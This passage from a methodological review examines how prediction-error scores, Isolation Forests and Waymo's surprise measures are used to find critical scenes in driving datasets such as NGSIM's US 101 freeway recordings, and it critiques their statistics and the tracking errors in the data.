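A plain threshold flags every scene whose score is above a chosen value, but that value is hard to choose. The sensor-network method uses the highest score in a separate validation set. This assumes the validation data are normal, and in unlabelled traffic a single glitch could set the threshold so high that almost no scenes would be flagged. Some systems in the 2024 survey try many thresholds and keep the one with the best balance of precision and recall, but that requires labels.

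Lyu and colleagues instead give the scene scores to an Isolation Forest, which rates a value as unusual if a few random cuts separate it from the rest. With only one number per scene, this adds very little. The forest can't find unusual combinations of features because there is only one feature, and, as in the earlier braking example, it also rates the lowest value as unusual. The formula that Zheng and colleagues derived gives the following results for six invented scenes:

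| Scene score | Expected path length | Isolation Forest score | Rank in the forest | Rank by scene score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.96 | 0.49 | 2 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 3.74 | 0.41 | 4 | 5 |
| 1.0 | 3.93 | 0.39 | 6 | 4 |
| 1.1 | 3.80 | 0.40 | 5 | 3 |
| 1.2 | 3.08 | 0.48 | 3 | 2 |
| 4.0 | 1.13 | 0.76 | 1 | 1 |

The best-forecast scene, with a score of 0.8, comes second in the forest's ranking, so reviewers with time for only two scenes would see the worst forecast and the best one. In a large dataset with a long upper tail, most flagged scenes would still have high scores, but some could be very predictable.

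The forest is also bad at ranking the most extreme scenes. By default, scikit-learn's widely used *IsolationForest* builds each tree from at most 256 scenes. Scenes that score above the highest of those 256 all end up in the same place in that tree, so it doesn't help rank them against each other. Sorting by the scene score avoids both problems and takes one line of code. An Isolation Forest makes more sense when each scene has several numbers, such as its largest sideways error, largest speed error and average residual.

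scikit-learn's source code first builds all the trees and scores the data, and only then uses the contamination setting to place the cut-off. Lyu and colleagues tried settings of 10%, 15% and 20%. For their 28,982 scenes, these should flag about 2,898, 4,347 and 5,796 scenes. But if the random seed stays the same, every scene keeps the same score and rank. With a different seed the trees change, and scenes with similar scores can swap places.

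They compared the rankings at the three settings to see how stable the method was. This check is much weaker than it looks, because the setting can't affect the ranking and any difference must come from the random trees. It doesn't show whether the ranking would stay stable with a different predictor, different weights in the residual or another week of traffic.

By default, current versions of scikit-learn flag any scene with an Isolation Forest score above 0.5. In the table, this flags only the scene that scored 4.0. Versions before 0.22 flagged 10% of scenes, so an old program may flag a very different number after an update. The software also reverses the sign of the scores, so the most unusual scenes have the lowest values, and sorting from high to low puts the most ordinary scenes first.

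At the rate in the 100-Car study, 28,982 five-second scenes would contain, on average, fewer than one crash or near-crash. A setting of 15% would still flag 4,347 of them, and a reviewer spending 30 seconds on each would need about 36 hours. It is more useful to take as many scenes from the top of the list as people have time to watch.

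## A test on freeway traffic in Los Angeles

Lyu and colleagues tested the procedure on 45 minutes of freeway traffic. They scored each scene by its largest residual and used an Isolation Forest to flag the most unusual 15%. About two-thirds of the flagged scenes had a time-to-collision (TTC) below 1.5 seconds, compared with about a tenth of the others. This is a strong link between forecast errors and a standard safety measure, though errors in the vehicle tracks could explain part of it. The researchers don't report checking the flagged scenes against crash records or human judgement.

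### The recordings

The tracks come from Next Generation Simulation (NGSIM), a US government programme that collected detailed traffic data for researchers. According to the Federal Highway Administration's *US Highway 101 Dataset* (2007), eight synchronised cameras on top of a 36-storey building filmed the southbound Hollywood Freeway from 7:50 to 8:35 a.m. on 15 June 2005, while congestion built up and then filled the road. The road has five main lanes and, for part of the way, an extra lane between an on-ramp and an off-ramp.

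Lyu and colleagues cut their 28,982 scenes from 6,101 vehicle tracks. They used 70% of the scenes for training, 20% for validation and 10% for testing.

The dataset is smaller than the number of scenes suggests. Forty-five minutes contain only 540 five-second intervals, so each supplied about 54 scenes on average. A car that brakes hard can be the ego vehicle in one scene and a neighbour in several others, so hundreds of flagged scenes might come from a few dozen events. The researchers don't say whether they kept scenes of the same moment together when they split the data. If they split it at random, some of the test events were also in the training data, from another car's position.

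### How good the forecasts were

The Transformer's forecasts were off by an average of 1.28 metres over the full 2.5 seconds, and by 1.59 metres at the end. The corresponding errors were 1.95 and 2.19 metres for an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a memory forward.

The Transformer clearly did better than the LSTM, but other results suggest that neither was very accurate. *Kinematic Single Vehicle Trajectory Prediction Baselines and Applications with the NGSIM Dataset* (2019) tested a simple forecast, that every vehicle keeps its present velocity. Its error on NGSIM data was 0.46 metres after one second, 1.24 after two and 2.27 after three. At 2.5 seconds the error would be roughly 1.7 metres, about the same as the Transformer's. Averaged over the 2.5 seconds, it would be roughly 0.7 metres, little more than half the Transformer's average.

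This comparison is rough because the scenes and coordinates differ, and published errors for constant velocity on NGSIM vary a lot. But the Transformer's average error also looks oddly high relative to its final error. An error that grows steadily from zero averages about half its final value. Here the average is 80% of the final value, which suggests that the forecasts were already off by almost a metre at the first step.

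An inaccurate predictor can still be useful for finding unusual scenes if its errors on them are much larger than its errors on ordinary scenes. Lyu and colleagues say their work is mainly about detection, and they plan to try stronger predictors to get sharper residuals. A comparison with a constant-velocity predictor would have shown whether the search needs a trained network.

### Stability and the five safety measures

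The researchers first used two measures to compare the rankings of scenes at their three contamination settings. Kendall's $\tau$ compares the order of every pair of scenes in two rankings and equals 1 if all the scenes are in the same order. The Jaccard index divides the number of scenes in both top lists by the number in either. For all four aggregators, both measures were between 0.97 and 1.00.

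These results provide almost no evidence about the method, because the contamination setting changes only the cut-off for flagging a scene. With a fixed random seed, both measures should be exactly 1. Lyu and colleagues also conclude that the setting affects how many scenes are flagged and not their order, but they present this as evidence that the detector is robust.

Next they compared the Isolation Forest's scores with five surrogate safety measures using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. A useful detector's scores should correlate negatively with TTC and the gap between vehicles, because small values of these are dangerous.

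| Safety measure | Maximum | Mean | 95th percentile | Mean of the $k$ largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh closing ratio | 0.312 | 0.088 | 0.290 | 0.256 |
| Sideways movement | 0.139 | 0.156 | 0.128 | 0.136 |
| Smallest gap along the road | −0.162 | −0.120 | −0.137 | −0.156 |
| Lowest TTC | −0.235 | −0.085 | −0.108 | −0.211 |
| Variation in relative speed | 0.298 | 0.194 | 0.304 | 0.281 |

All the correlations have the expected sign, but they are weak. With a correlation of 0.312, of two scenes picked at random, the one with the higher anomaly score would also have the higher closing ratio only about 60% of the time. The correlations may be weak partly because the Isolation Forest also gives high scores to the best-forecast scenes.

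The researchers chose the maximum because it did best on three of the five measures and nearly as well as the 95th percentile on relative speed. They infer that many dangerous events are short, sharp departures from the forecast. Their inference is plausible, but the lowest TTC in a scene is also an extreme value, and a brief tracking error can produce both a very large residual and a very low TTC.

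Lyu and colleagues say the correlations are modest because the safety measures mostly cover two vehicles at a time and so miss more complex dangers. They may be right. But if a high correlation supports the method and a low one only shows the limits of the safety measures, this test can't count against the method.

### The overlap with simpler rules

The researchers compared their residual method with two simpler ones. The first was a rule that flagged every scene in which the TTC fell below 1.5 seconds. The second was another Isolation Forest, which used four numbers per scene instead of forecast errors: the lowest TTC, the smallest distance, the largest speed difference and the largest acceleration. The residual method flagged 2,832 scenes, the TTC rule 3,507 and the second forest 2,835.

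| Scenes | Number |
|---|---|
| Flagged by the residual method only | 388 |
| Flagged by the residual method and the TTC rule | 219 |
| Flagged by the residual method and the second forest | 512 |
| Flagged by all three | 1,713 |
| Flagged by the TTC rule but not the residual method | 1,575 |
| Flagged by the second forest but not the residual method | 610 |

The last two rows can include some of the same scenes.

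If 2,832 scenes were 15% of those scored, the researchers scored about 18,900 scenes. That is fewer than the whole dataset but far more than the 8,695 scenes held out for validation and testing, so more than half of the scored scenes must have come from the training set. Early stopping limits how many of these the network could have memorised, but a fair test would use only scenes the network hadn't trained on.

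Of the flagged scenes, 1,932 (68%) had a TTC below 1.5 seconds, compared with 10% of the roughly 16,000 scenes that the method didn't flag. That is almost four times the 530 or so flagged scenes that would have had such a low TTC if the flags were unrelated to it. This is the study's strongest result because the predictor was trained without any TTC values.

This figure is consistent with a correlation of only −0.235. If the anomaly score separated the flagged 15% from the rest as the counts show, but carried no other information about TTC, the correlation would be about −0.22. So the score seems to carry some information about TTC at the top of the list and very little below it. The weak correlations are therefore less of a drawback for a reviewer who will watch only the top of the list.

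The method still missed 1,575 of the 3,507 low-TTC scenes, or 45%. Some of these misses may be reasonable. If a car approaches a queue at a steady rate and slows down in the usual way, its TTC can be low even though a predictor forecasts its motion well. The residuals also cover only the second half of each scene, so a close approach in the first half may not affect them. Other misses may involve dangerous behaviour common enough for the network to learn. Without labels, we can't tell how many misses belong to each group.

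Not all the low-TTC scenes are dangerous, either. The TTC rule flagged 12% of all scenes, or about 19% of those the researchers seem to have scored, which is far too many for a rule meant to find rare events. Malazizi, Sartipi and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *HIA-GAT* when they labelled frames from this freeway and from Interstate 80 near San Francisco. Even a TTC below half a second occurred somewhere on the road in about 5% to 14% of frames.

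Slow traffic is one explanation. If a car is two metres behind another and closing at 1.5 m/s, the TTC is 1.3 seconds, but the driver can avoid a collision by braking gently, at less than 0.6 m/s². This happens all the time in traffic jams. The whole dataset probably contains hardly any near-crashes, so agreement with the TTC rule is mostly agreement about situations that are not near-crashes.

The second forest, which needed no predictor, is a harder comparison for the residual method. It flagged 2,225 of the scenes the residual method found, or 79% of them, so training a Transformer changed about a fifth of the list.

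### The 388 extra scenes

Lyu and colleagues emphasise the 388 scenes that neither baseline flagged, which they say include subtle dangers such as unstable following, sideways drift and braking in reaction to another car. In one of these scenes, which they show in detail, the car in front drifts sideways and the car behind brakes abruptly, but the TTC never falls below 1.5 seconds. A reviewer would probably want to see this scene, and a plain TTC rule would have left it out. However, it involves only two vehicles, so it doesn't illustrate the researchers' main objection to TTC.

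One example can't show what the other 387 scenes contain. The number of scenes that neither baseline flagged isn't evidence of quality either, because a worse detector would pick more of them. A random selection of 2,832 scenes would have included more than 2,100.

They also reported that the lowest TTC averaged 1.48 seconds in flagged scenes and 2.56 seconds in unflagged ones. The smallest distance averaged 12.78 metres in flagged scenes against 15.59 in the others, and the largest acceleration averaged 4.85 m/s² against 2.93. All three differences suggest more danger in the flagged scenes, but some of the figures are hard to believe.

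The TTC for unflagged scenes is given as 2.56 ± 0.32 seconds. If 0.32 is the standard deviation, then 1.5 seconds lies $k = (2.56 - 1.5)/0.32 \approx 3.3$ standard deviations below the average. Whatever the shape of the distribution, the share of scenes below that point can be at most

$$\frac{1}{1 + k^2} \approx 8.4\%$$

With a bell curve it would be about one in 2,000. The counts imply 9.8%, which is impossible if both the 15% setting and the standard deviation are right. The researchers don't explain what the ± means, so it may not be a standard deviation.

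The speeds are stranger, because the largest speed difference between vehicles averaged 18.5 m/s (67 km/h) in the scenes that count as normal. A plot of speeds on this freeway in *Massive Trajectory Matching and Construction from Aerial Videos* (2022) peaks at around 40 km/h. NGSIM's original tables use feet, so the speeds may not have been converted to metres per second. A difference of 18.5 feet per second (5.6 m/s) would be much more believable. If the TTC calculation combined unconverted speeds with distances in metres, every TTC would be less than a third of its true value, which would also help explain why so many scenes fell below 1.5 seconds. This is only a guess, and errors in the tracks could also have inflated the speed differences.

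### Errors in the tracks

In 2007 the Federal Highway Administration called the NGSIM datasets the most detailed and accurate field data yet collected for simulating traffic. Researchers have since found serious errors in them. Coifman and Li (2017), in *A critical evaluation of the Next Generation Simulation (NGSIM) vehicle trajectory dataset*, concluded that the errors were too severe to correct by cleaning or interpolating the published tracks. Lyu and colleagues cite this paper only as the source of their dataset.

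Several of these errors affect the Los Angeles recordings. *The highD Dataset* (2018) reports false collisions and physically illogical speeds and accelerations in NGSIM's freeway data. *Microscopic Calibration and Validation of Car-Following Models* (2014) lists negative speeds, negative gaps between vehicles, and vehicles that suddenly jump forwards, backwards or sideways. *Using Empirical Trajectory Data to Design Connected Autonomous Vehicle Controllers* reports that more than 11% of the recorded accelerations in the first 15 minutes on US 101 were stronger than 3 m/s², whether the vehicle was speeding up or braking. That is close to the braking a driver would need in a fairly serious conflict, and people are very unlikely to have driven like this for a tenth of the time.

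The most detailed measurements come from Interstate 80. *A New Method for Validating and Generating Vehicle Trajectories* (Coifman and Li, 2022) compared the published tracks with the original video. Within 80 metres of road, the error in one lorry's recorded position ranged from 1.2 metres in one direction to 7.3 metres in the other. Another vehicle's sideways position was wrong by up to a metre during a lane change. Recorded speeds tended to stay constant and then jump, so the accelerations were mostly zero with occasional large peaks.

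Another error occurs at the joins between cameras. The NGSIM team had assumed that each camera's view began exactly where the previous one ended. *Partial trajectory method to align and validate successive video cameras* (Coifman and Li, 2024) reports that the views overlapped by about 1 to 3.7 metres. The published tracks include each overlap twice, so vehicles seem to speed up as they cross it. In most lanes, the median speed of all vehicles peaks near each join.

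An error like this could make both the residual method and the TTC rule flag a scene in which no driver did anything unusual. Suppose two cars travel at 11 m/s, 12 metres apart, and the one behind crosses a join. Over the overlap, its apparent speed doubles to 22 m/s. The predicted speed is still 11 m/s, so with a weight of 0.5 the speed error alone adds 5.5 to the residual, more than four times the Transformer's average position error. The car also appears to be closing on the one ahead at 11 m/s, which gives a TTC of 12/11, or about 1.1 seconds. Smoothing in the published tracks would lower and widen the peak in speed, but the errors in the residual and the TTC would still occur together.

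The predictor can't learn to expect these peaks, because its inputs are positions relative to the ego vehicle, which don't show where on the road the cars are. With eight cameras over 640 metres, a car travelling at 11 m/s would reach a new join between camera views about every seven seconds, so many scenes would contain at least one crossing. Coifman and Li measured only Interstate 80, so it is uncertain whether the views also overlap on US 101. But the same programme produced both datasets, and both contain the other kinds of error.

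The overlap between large residuals and low TTC is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears. Both measures come from the same tracks, so they can overlap because a scene was dangerous or because its tracks were wrong. Taking the maximum makes this problem worse, and all the position errors that Coifman and Li describe are small enough to pass the researchers' 10-metre filter.

### Four groups of forecast errors

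To see what kinds of scenes they had flagged, the researchers grouped them with K-means, an algorithm that places each item in the group whose centre is nearest. They described each scene by the maximum, mean and standard deviation of its sideways position error and of its speed error. They chose four groups because that number gave the clearest separation. They named each group after the behaviour it seemed to represent and examined one example from each.

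For every example, known tracking errors offer another possible explanation.

| Group | What the example shows | Tracking error that could look similar |
|---|---|---|
| Unstable car-following | The speed difference keeps changing sign and the follower's acceleration oscillates rapidly | False switching between hard acceleration and hard braking |
| Sudden acceleration or braking | A car accelerates hard towards the one ahead, then brakes sharply | A false burst of speed where two camera views meet |
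| Mild sideways drift | A car moves gradually sideways and back at almost constant speed | A sideways position error of up to a metre |
| Abrupt sideways manoeuvre | A car suddenly changes lanes across the path of the one behind, at a steady speed | A sudden sideways jump in the track |

The first example is the most doubtful. Lyu and colleagues interpret the rapid oscillations as a driver constantly adjusting the accelerator and brake. But *Using Empirical Trajectory Data to Design Connected Autonomous Vehicle Controllers* attributes almost the same pattern, in a track from this freeway, to errors in processing the data. The lane change is easier to believe, because cars entering and leaving at the ramps often have to change lanes.

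The researchers rescaled each of the six numbers so that the smallest value was 0 and the largest was 1. The largest sideways error averaged 0.194 in the "abrupt sideways manoeuvre" group and less than 0.05 in the other groups, so a few scenes must have far larger errors than the rest. If an error of 0.194 meant missing a whole lane change, about 3.7 metres, the largest error would be around 19 metres, more than the width of all five main lanes. So either the typical error in this group was much smaller than a lane change, or some of the tracks were badly wrong.

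The groups also depend on the six numbers used to form them. Three describe sideways errors and three describe speed errors, and two of the four groups have mostly sideways errors while the other two have mostly speed errors. The grouping is a convenient way to organise a reviewer's list, but it doesn't show that the freeway has four types of danger. The researchers don't report how many scenes each group contains, so it isn't clear which kind is most common.

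A reviewer could check the results by watching the original video, which is included in the public dataset. At 30 seconds per scene, watching all 388 extra scenes would take a little over three hours. Equal-sized samples of the 1,575 low-TTC scenes that the method left out, and of scenes that none of the methods flagged, would each take about as long. Another check would be to repeat the experiment with better tracks. *Spatial-Temporal Deep Embedding for Vehicle Trajectory Reconstruction from High-Angle Video* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2022) reprocessed all the public US 101 videos with a new tracking method and released the results. If a scene ranked near the top with both sets of tracks, its score would be much less likely to be due to a tracking error.

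## Measuring surprise against several possible futures

Better tracks would remove some false alarms, but a predictor that makes only one forecast also creates others. Suppose a car approaches a fork where half of all drivers go left and half go right, and nothing in its movement shows which way it will go. In 2.5 seconds it will be either 5 metres left or 5 metres right of the line straight ahead. A predictor trained to minimise squared error will forecast the average position, straight ahead between the branches. Whichever branch the driver takes, the forecast will be off by 5 metres, more than three times the Transformer's average error at the end of its forecasts in Los Angeles.

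Only a car that drove straight into the barrier between the branches would have a position error near zero. A distance-based residual therefore ranks the crash as less surprising than taking either branch. Drivers often face similar choices, for instance at a freeway exit or when a traffic light turns yellow.

### Probabilities for several paths

A predictor can avoid this problem by forecasting several paths and giving each a probability. Dinparastdjadid and colleagues used a Waymo model that does this. For each future moment, the model places a bell curve around each path's forecast position to describe how far from it the car might be. The curves get wider further into the future. Adding them together, weighted by the probability of each path, gives a map of how likely each position is. At the fork, the map has a peak on each branch and a valley at the barrier. The model's inputs include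 lane connections, stop lines and traffic lights, which indicate where drivers have to choose.

The standard measure of how improbable an outcome was is its surprisal:

$$S(x) = -\log P(x)$$

Here $P(x)$ is the probability the predictor gave to outcome $x$. Suppose it gives each branch 49.5% and the barrier 1%. With natural logarithms, going left or right has a surprisal of $-\ln 0.495 = 0.70$. Hitting the barrier has a surprisal of $-\ln 0.01 = 4.61$, so the crash now ranks first.

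However, surprisal is above zero even for the most likely outcome. If a car on a straight road has a 99% chance of staying in its lane and does so, its surprisal is 0.01. The car at the fork scores 70 times as much for an equally ordinary action. At a junction with five equally likely exits, every choice would score 1.61, so searching by surprisal would favour complicated junctions.

Surprisal is also awkward for positions, which vary continuously. The probability of any exact position is zero, so one has to divide the road into cells, and the result depends on their size. If the forecast is a bell curve along the road with a standard deviation of 1 metre, a car at the centre of the curve has a surprisal of about 1.0 with one-metre cells, 3.2 with ten-centimetre cells and 5.5 with one-centimetre cells.

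Dinparastdjadid and colleagues proposed Residual Information to solve both problems. It compares the observed outcome with the most likely one:

$$h_r(x) = \log \frac{\max_{x'} P(x')}{P(x)}$$

Both branches of the fork now score 0, and the barrier scores $\ln(0.495/0.01) = 3.90$. As the cells shrink, their size cancels out of the ratio, so the formula also works with continuous positions.

When the prediction is a single bell curve, Residual Information is half the square of the error measured in standard deviations. It therefore needs no separate scaling step, unlike distance-based residuals, as long as the predictor estimates its own uncertainty well.

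With several possible paths, the measure can still score an ordinary choice as surprising. Suppose both branches are equally likely, but predicted positions on the right-hand branch are twice as spread out, both along the road and across it. The probability density there peaks at only a quarter of its height on the other branch, so a car that goes right scores $\ln 4 = 1.39$ even if it is exactly at that branch's most likely position.

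### Comparing an old forecast with a new one

Surprisal and Residual Information compare a car's present position with a forecast made a little earlier. The history window, $h$, is the time between the forecast and the present. If $h$ is one second, both measures depend on how likely the car's present position seemed one second ago.

Another approach is to compare two forecasts for the same future time $t+z$, one made at time $t-h$ and the other at time $t$, where $z$ is the lookahead time. This can reveal a sudden action sooner. A car that brakes at 4 m/s² is only 8 centimetres behind its expected position after 0.2 seconds. But a new forecast based on continued braking would place the car, two seconds later, almost 10 metres behind where the old forecast placed it.

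Bayesian surprise measures how much the forecast changed. If $P$ is the older forecast and $Q$ the newer one, it is

$$D(Q \,\|\, P) = \int Q(x) \log \frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}\,dx$$

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero only if the two forecasts are identical. They almost never are, because the newer forecast is made closer to the predicted moment and is usually more certain. If a bell-curve forecast keeps its centre but its standard deviation shrinks from 1 metre to 0.5, Bayesian surprise is 0.32, although nothing unexpected has happened. Bayesian surprise also rises when a driver settles on one of several ordinary options. Dinparastdjadid and colleagues give the example of a car on a highway with its turn signal on, whose driver may be about to change lanes or may have forgotten to switch the signal off. Neither would surprise anyone.

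Their second measure, Antithesis, leaves out these ordinary changes. It uses the same formula but counts an outcome only if it meets two conditions:

- the older forecast made it unlikely, meaning that $\log P(x)$ was below its average under that forecast;
- the newer forecast makes it more likely than before.

The narrowing bell curve scores zero because the only positions that become more likely are near the centre, and these were already likely under the older forecast.

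The table compares the four measures on the fork and on a freeway exit. At the exit, the older forecast gives a 90% probability to staying on the freeway, 9% to leaving and 1% to hitting the barrier. In every row, the newer forecast gives 98% to what the car is starting to do and 1% to each alternative.

| What the car does | Surprisal | Residual Information | Bayesian surprise | Antithesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
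| Goes left at the fork | 0.70 | 0 | 0.63 | 0 |
| Hits the barrier at the fork | 4.61 | 3.90 | 4.42 | 4.49 |
| Takes the freeway exit | 2.41 | 2.30 | 2.29 | 2.34 |

All four measures rank the crash first, and the two new ones give the ordinary choice at the fork a score of zero. But taking the exit scores about half as much as hitting the barrier, even though roughly one driver in eleven takes the exit. The new measures remove false alarms when the options are about equally likely, but they are less effective when an ordinary choice is less common than the alternative. Dinparastdjadid and colleagues suggest that users of Antithesis could adjust the threshold for what counts as unlikely.

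### Tests of the measures

The 2023 demonstration used only two events, which the researchers chose because a driver had done something surprising. In one, a car suddenly cut in front of another. In the other, a car stopped abruptly during a right turn and the car behind had to react. As the researchers expected, Antithesis was zero more often than Bayesian surprise was. Longer history windows gave Antithesis higher and earlier peaks, while the lookahead time had no consistent effect. Such a test can show that the measures respond to surprising behaviour, but not how many false alarms they would raise in an hour of ordinary traffic.

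A larger test came from outside Waymo. Mao (2026), in *Comparing Waymo’s ‘Surprise’-Based Metrics with Classic Surrogate Safety Metrics*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, applied the measures to cut-ins in highD, the drone recordings from German highways. Mao compared them with time headway, calculated as the gap to the car ahead divided by the following car's speed, and labelled a sample of events by hand as critical or not. Average precision, which summarises precision across all levels of recall and is 1 for a perfect ranking, was:

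- 0.982 for time headway;
- 0.949 for Antithesis;
- 0.912 for Bayesian surprise;
- 0.781 for Residual Information.

The comparison favoured headway because Mao's labels used a three-second headway as the boundary of a critical event, and the headway method used the same boundary to select cut-ins. A detection rule that combined three of the surprise measures added only nine cut-ins to the 1,216 that headway found.

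The thesis also doesn't test the main advantage of the new measures, because its predictor makes a single constant-velocity forecast with one bell curve around it. This may explain why the median Antithesis was 1.15 in steady car-following, where a measure designed to ignore ordinary driving should usually be zero. The largest Residual Information in the same driving was 185.8, which under a single bell curve would put the car 19 standard deviations from its forecast position. That should practically never happen, so either the tracks contained errors or the curve gave large deviations far too little probability. Extreme scores depend heavily on the curve's tails, and the predictor has very little data for learning them.

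### What Waymo did next

Waymo's later work uses surprise to model how people avoid collisions. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025), a study by Waymo and Delft University of Technology, presents a simulated driver that predicts many possible paths for another vehicle and checks whether its own plan still works. *Nature Communications* published it in 2026. Waymo (2026) calls the model ReD, short for Reference Driver, and uses it as a benchmark for how well its autonomous vehicles avoid crashes.

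The simulated driver prefers to stay in its lane, keep its speed and avoid collisions and harsh braking or steering. It uses Residual Information to measure how badly its current plan is likely to do by these standards. This surprise builds up over time, and when it reaches a threshold, the driver makes a new plan. In one simulation, the car ahead braked suddenly. The driver took 0.6 seconds to perceive this, another 0.6 to accumulate enough surprise and 0.2 to move its foot to the brake, for a total of 1.4 seconds.

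The researchers tuned the model by hand on two kinds of conflict, a car ahead braking and an oncoming car crossing into the driver's lane. They then tested it on a third, in which a car turned right into the driver's path without yielding. Its median reaction times were generally within 0.2 seconds of people's in a driving simulator. The model has so far been tested with only one other vehicle at a time, and it assumes this vehicle doesn't react to what the driver does.

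This work addresses a problem the 2023 paper left open, which is how to ignore surprises that don't matter to a particular driver. A car that stops unexpectedly on a parallel road may have high Residual Information, but it doesn't affect anyone on this road. In the newer model, an event raises surprise only if it makes the driver's current plan worse. The same idea could help filter search results, but Schumann and colleagues tested only how well the model reproduced human reactions and didn't use it to search recordings.

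They also found that ADAPT, a learned predictor, didn't reproduce human behaviour well when they tried it on the oncoming car. They think this was partly because its training data contained too few critical situations. Some of this error is acceptable in a search for critical events, which relies on those events being hard to predict, but a predictor that is wrong about them may also give them the wrong probabilities.

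All these measures need something unexpected to happen, or at least to begin. *Surprise Potential as a Measure of Interactivity in Driving Scenarios* (Ding, Veer and colleagues, 2025) instead changes one vehicle's recorded motion, for example by making it brake suddenly, and measures how far this shifts the forecasts for other road users. Steady tailgating, which an ordinary forecast error would miss, should score high because the follower would have to react sharply if the leader braked. The score depends on the predictor responding realistically to an invented event, even though it may have been trained on few real ones like it.

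### Errors in a model's own features

A model can forecast a summary of the future instead of positions. Jaiswal (2026), in *Zero-Label Driving Scenario Complexity Detection via Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture*, did this with 1,322 five-second scenarios from nuPlan, a public collection of urban driving data. One network, the encoder, turned the first half of each scenario into 128 numbers, called features, and a second network used them to forecast the features of the second half. A slowly updated copy of the encoder computed the actual features of the second half, and the score was the distance between the forecast and actual features. Neither training nor scoring used labels.

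To evaluate the scores, Jaiswal used tags that come with nuPlan. A scenario counted as complex if it had any of 18 tags for turns across traffic, crosswalks, nearby pedestrians or high sideways acceleration. 577 scenarios were complex, or 43.6%, which is also the precision a random selection would have.

| Method | Precision in the top 5% | Top 10% | Top 20% | Top 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 56.1% | 57.6% | 55.3% | 52.8% |
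| Same model, untrained | 65.2% | 55.3% | 50.0% | 47.7% |
| Constant velocity | 50.0% | 40.9% | 39.8% | 41.7% |

The trained model beat chance at every cut-off, by at most 14 percentage points. The constant-velocity forecast fell two to four points below chance beyond the top 5%. Jaiswal explains that many complex events begin with a slow, controlled approach, which constant velocity forecasts well. But a shortfall that small could easily be luck, so it is safer to conclude that the forecast's errors carried almost no information about these tags.

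The untrained model, whose weights were random, did best in the top 5%, where 43 of its 66 scenarios were complex, compared with 37 for the trained model. Jaiswal attributes this to sampling variance. That could explain its lead over the trained model, but a random selection would include 43 or more complex scenarios well under once in a thousand tries. Even a random network may respond to simple properties such as the number of road users or their speed, and this may also explain some of the trained model's success.

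The fork problem may be another cause. The model makes only one forecast of the features, so it can't represent two possible futures. Three of its five highest-scoring tags marked the start of a turn. The highest-scoring tag was stopping at a traffic light with no car ahead, which drivers do every day.

Complex scenarios also aren't necessarily dangerous. Most drivers who turn across traffic or stop for a pedestrian do so safely, and the tags don't record whether anyone came close to a crash. Scenarios with several pedestrians nearby were among the lowest-scoring, although a pedestrian would be badly hurt in a crash. Jaiswal expects more striking precision figures on data where complex scenarios are rarer, but precision would fall. If one scenario in a thousand were complex and the trained model separated them equally well, precision in its top 5% would be about 0.2%.

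### Colour and impossible events

Jaiswal's inputs were positions, speeds, directions and types of road user, so the prediction errors couldn't come from shadows or paintwork. In models that forecast video, such visual details can cause errors. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev, 2026) tested several of these models, which also forecast features instead of pixels.

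In one test, a simulated agent moved a block. The researchers either gave models the wrong action or changed the colours in the image, adjusting the two so that they altered the pixels by a similar amount. Both raised the error, but for one model the colour change raised it 16 times as much. But when the researchers shifted the colours throughout a clip, the error of another model, V-JEPA2-L, fell slightly. That model also had higher average errors on a single repeated frame, in which nothing moved, than on the original videos.

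Their most direct test of surprise used a ball that fell towards either a solid platform or an opening, then either stopped at that height or kept falling. Stopping over the opening and falling through the platform are impossible, so a model whose error measured physical surprise would have larger errors for those two events. V-JEPA2-G had larger average errors whenever the ball stopped, so on the platform its error was higher for the possible event than for the impossible one. The researchers also chose a fixed threshold using separate clips, and it wrongly flagged about 69% of the possible events, including every ball that stopped normally on the platform.

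*Probing Where Surprise Happens* (Xu and Cai, 2026) looked at where in the image prediction errors occurred. It compared matched videos of possible events and impossible ones, such as an object violating continuity of motion. In one pair, three models had larger errors for the possible event where the two videos differed. Xu and Cai suspect this was because an object moved there only in the possible version, but they haven't tested this.

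They also compared the average error over the whole image with the average over only the patches where the impossible event was visible. For one model, early in its training, the two averages led to different verdicts on 43 of 150 pairs (28.7%). The whole-image average was right for 66 pairs and the patch average for 71, so neither was better than chance. Averaging over the whole image can hide a small event, just as averaging all the residuals in a traffic scene can hide one car's hard braking. It can also produce the right answer because of errors elsewhere in the image.

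Neither study used road video, so the size of these effects in traffic is unknown. But dashboard cameras record changes in colour and brightness whenever a car enters a tunnel or turns towards a low sun. A team ranking such video by forecast error could test for these effects by recolouring a sample of ordinary clips and seeing how far they move up the ranking.

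## Unusual driving and dangerous driving

Even if the predictor ignored colour, shadows and tracking errors, searching by prediction error would still find unusual driving, much of which is harmless. The method assumes both that the predictor forecasts critical events badly and that the scenes it forecasts badly are critical. Either assumption can be false even if the other is true.

| | Small forecast error | Large forecast error |
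|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | A car follows steadily, ten metres behind another at 30 m/s; two cars drift slowly together until they touch | The car in front brakes hard and the follower barely stops |
| Harmless | A car keeps its lane in light traffic | A driver makes a U-turn on an empty road |

The search handles the lane-keeping and the hard braking correctly. It misses the tailgating and the slow drift, and it flags the U-turn by mistake. The misses are more serious, because a reviewer can dismiss the U-turn in half a minute but won't see tailgating that ranks too low on the list.

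### Are dangerous events hard to forecast?

Drivers also predict what other drivers will do, so many conflicts probably begin with something nobody expected. A search by prediction error may therefore miss a minute of steady tailgating but still find the near-crash when the car ahead brakes. That is enough for a team collecting near-crashes, but not for one measuring how often drivers follow too closely.

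In many crashes, though, the dangerous road user just carries on as before. *RCG* (Stoler, Yang et al., 2025) labelled the behaviour of 385 road users in about 144 crashes filmed by surveillance cameras. It judged 117 behaviours unsafe, and in 83 of these (71%) the road user made no manoeuvre. Nearly all of the 234 behaviours judged safe were braking or swerving. A predictor would probably have forecast many of the unsafe road users well and been wrong about the people who tried to avoid them. The scene still gets a high score if somebody reacts in time, but otherwise only the impact is unexpected, and it may come after the forecast ends. *RCG* selected clips that showed subtle or reactive behaviour, so these shares may not hold for crashes in general.

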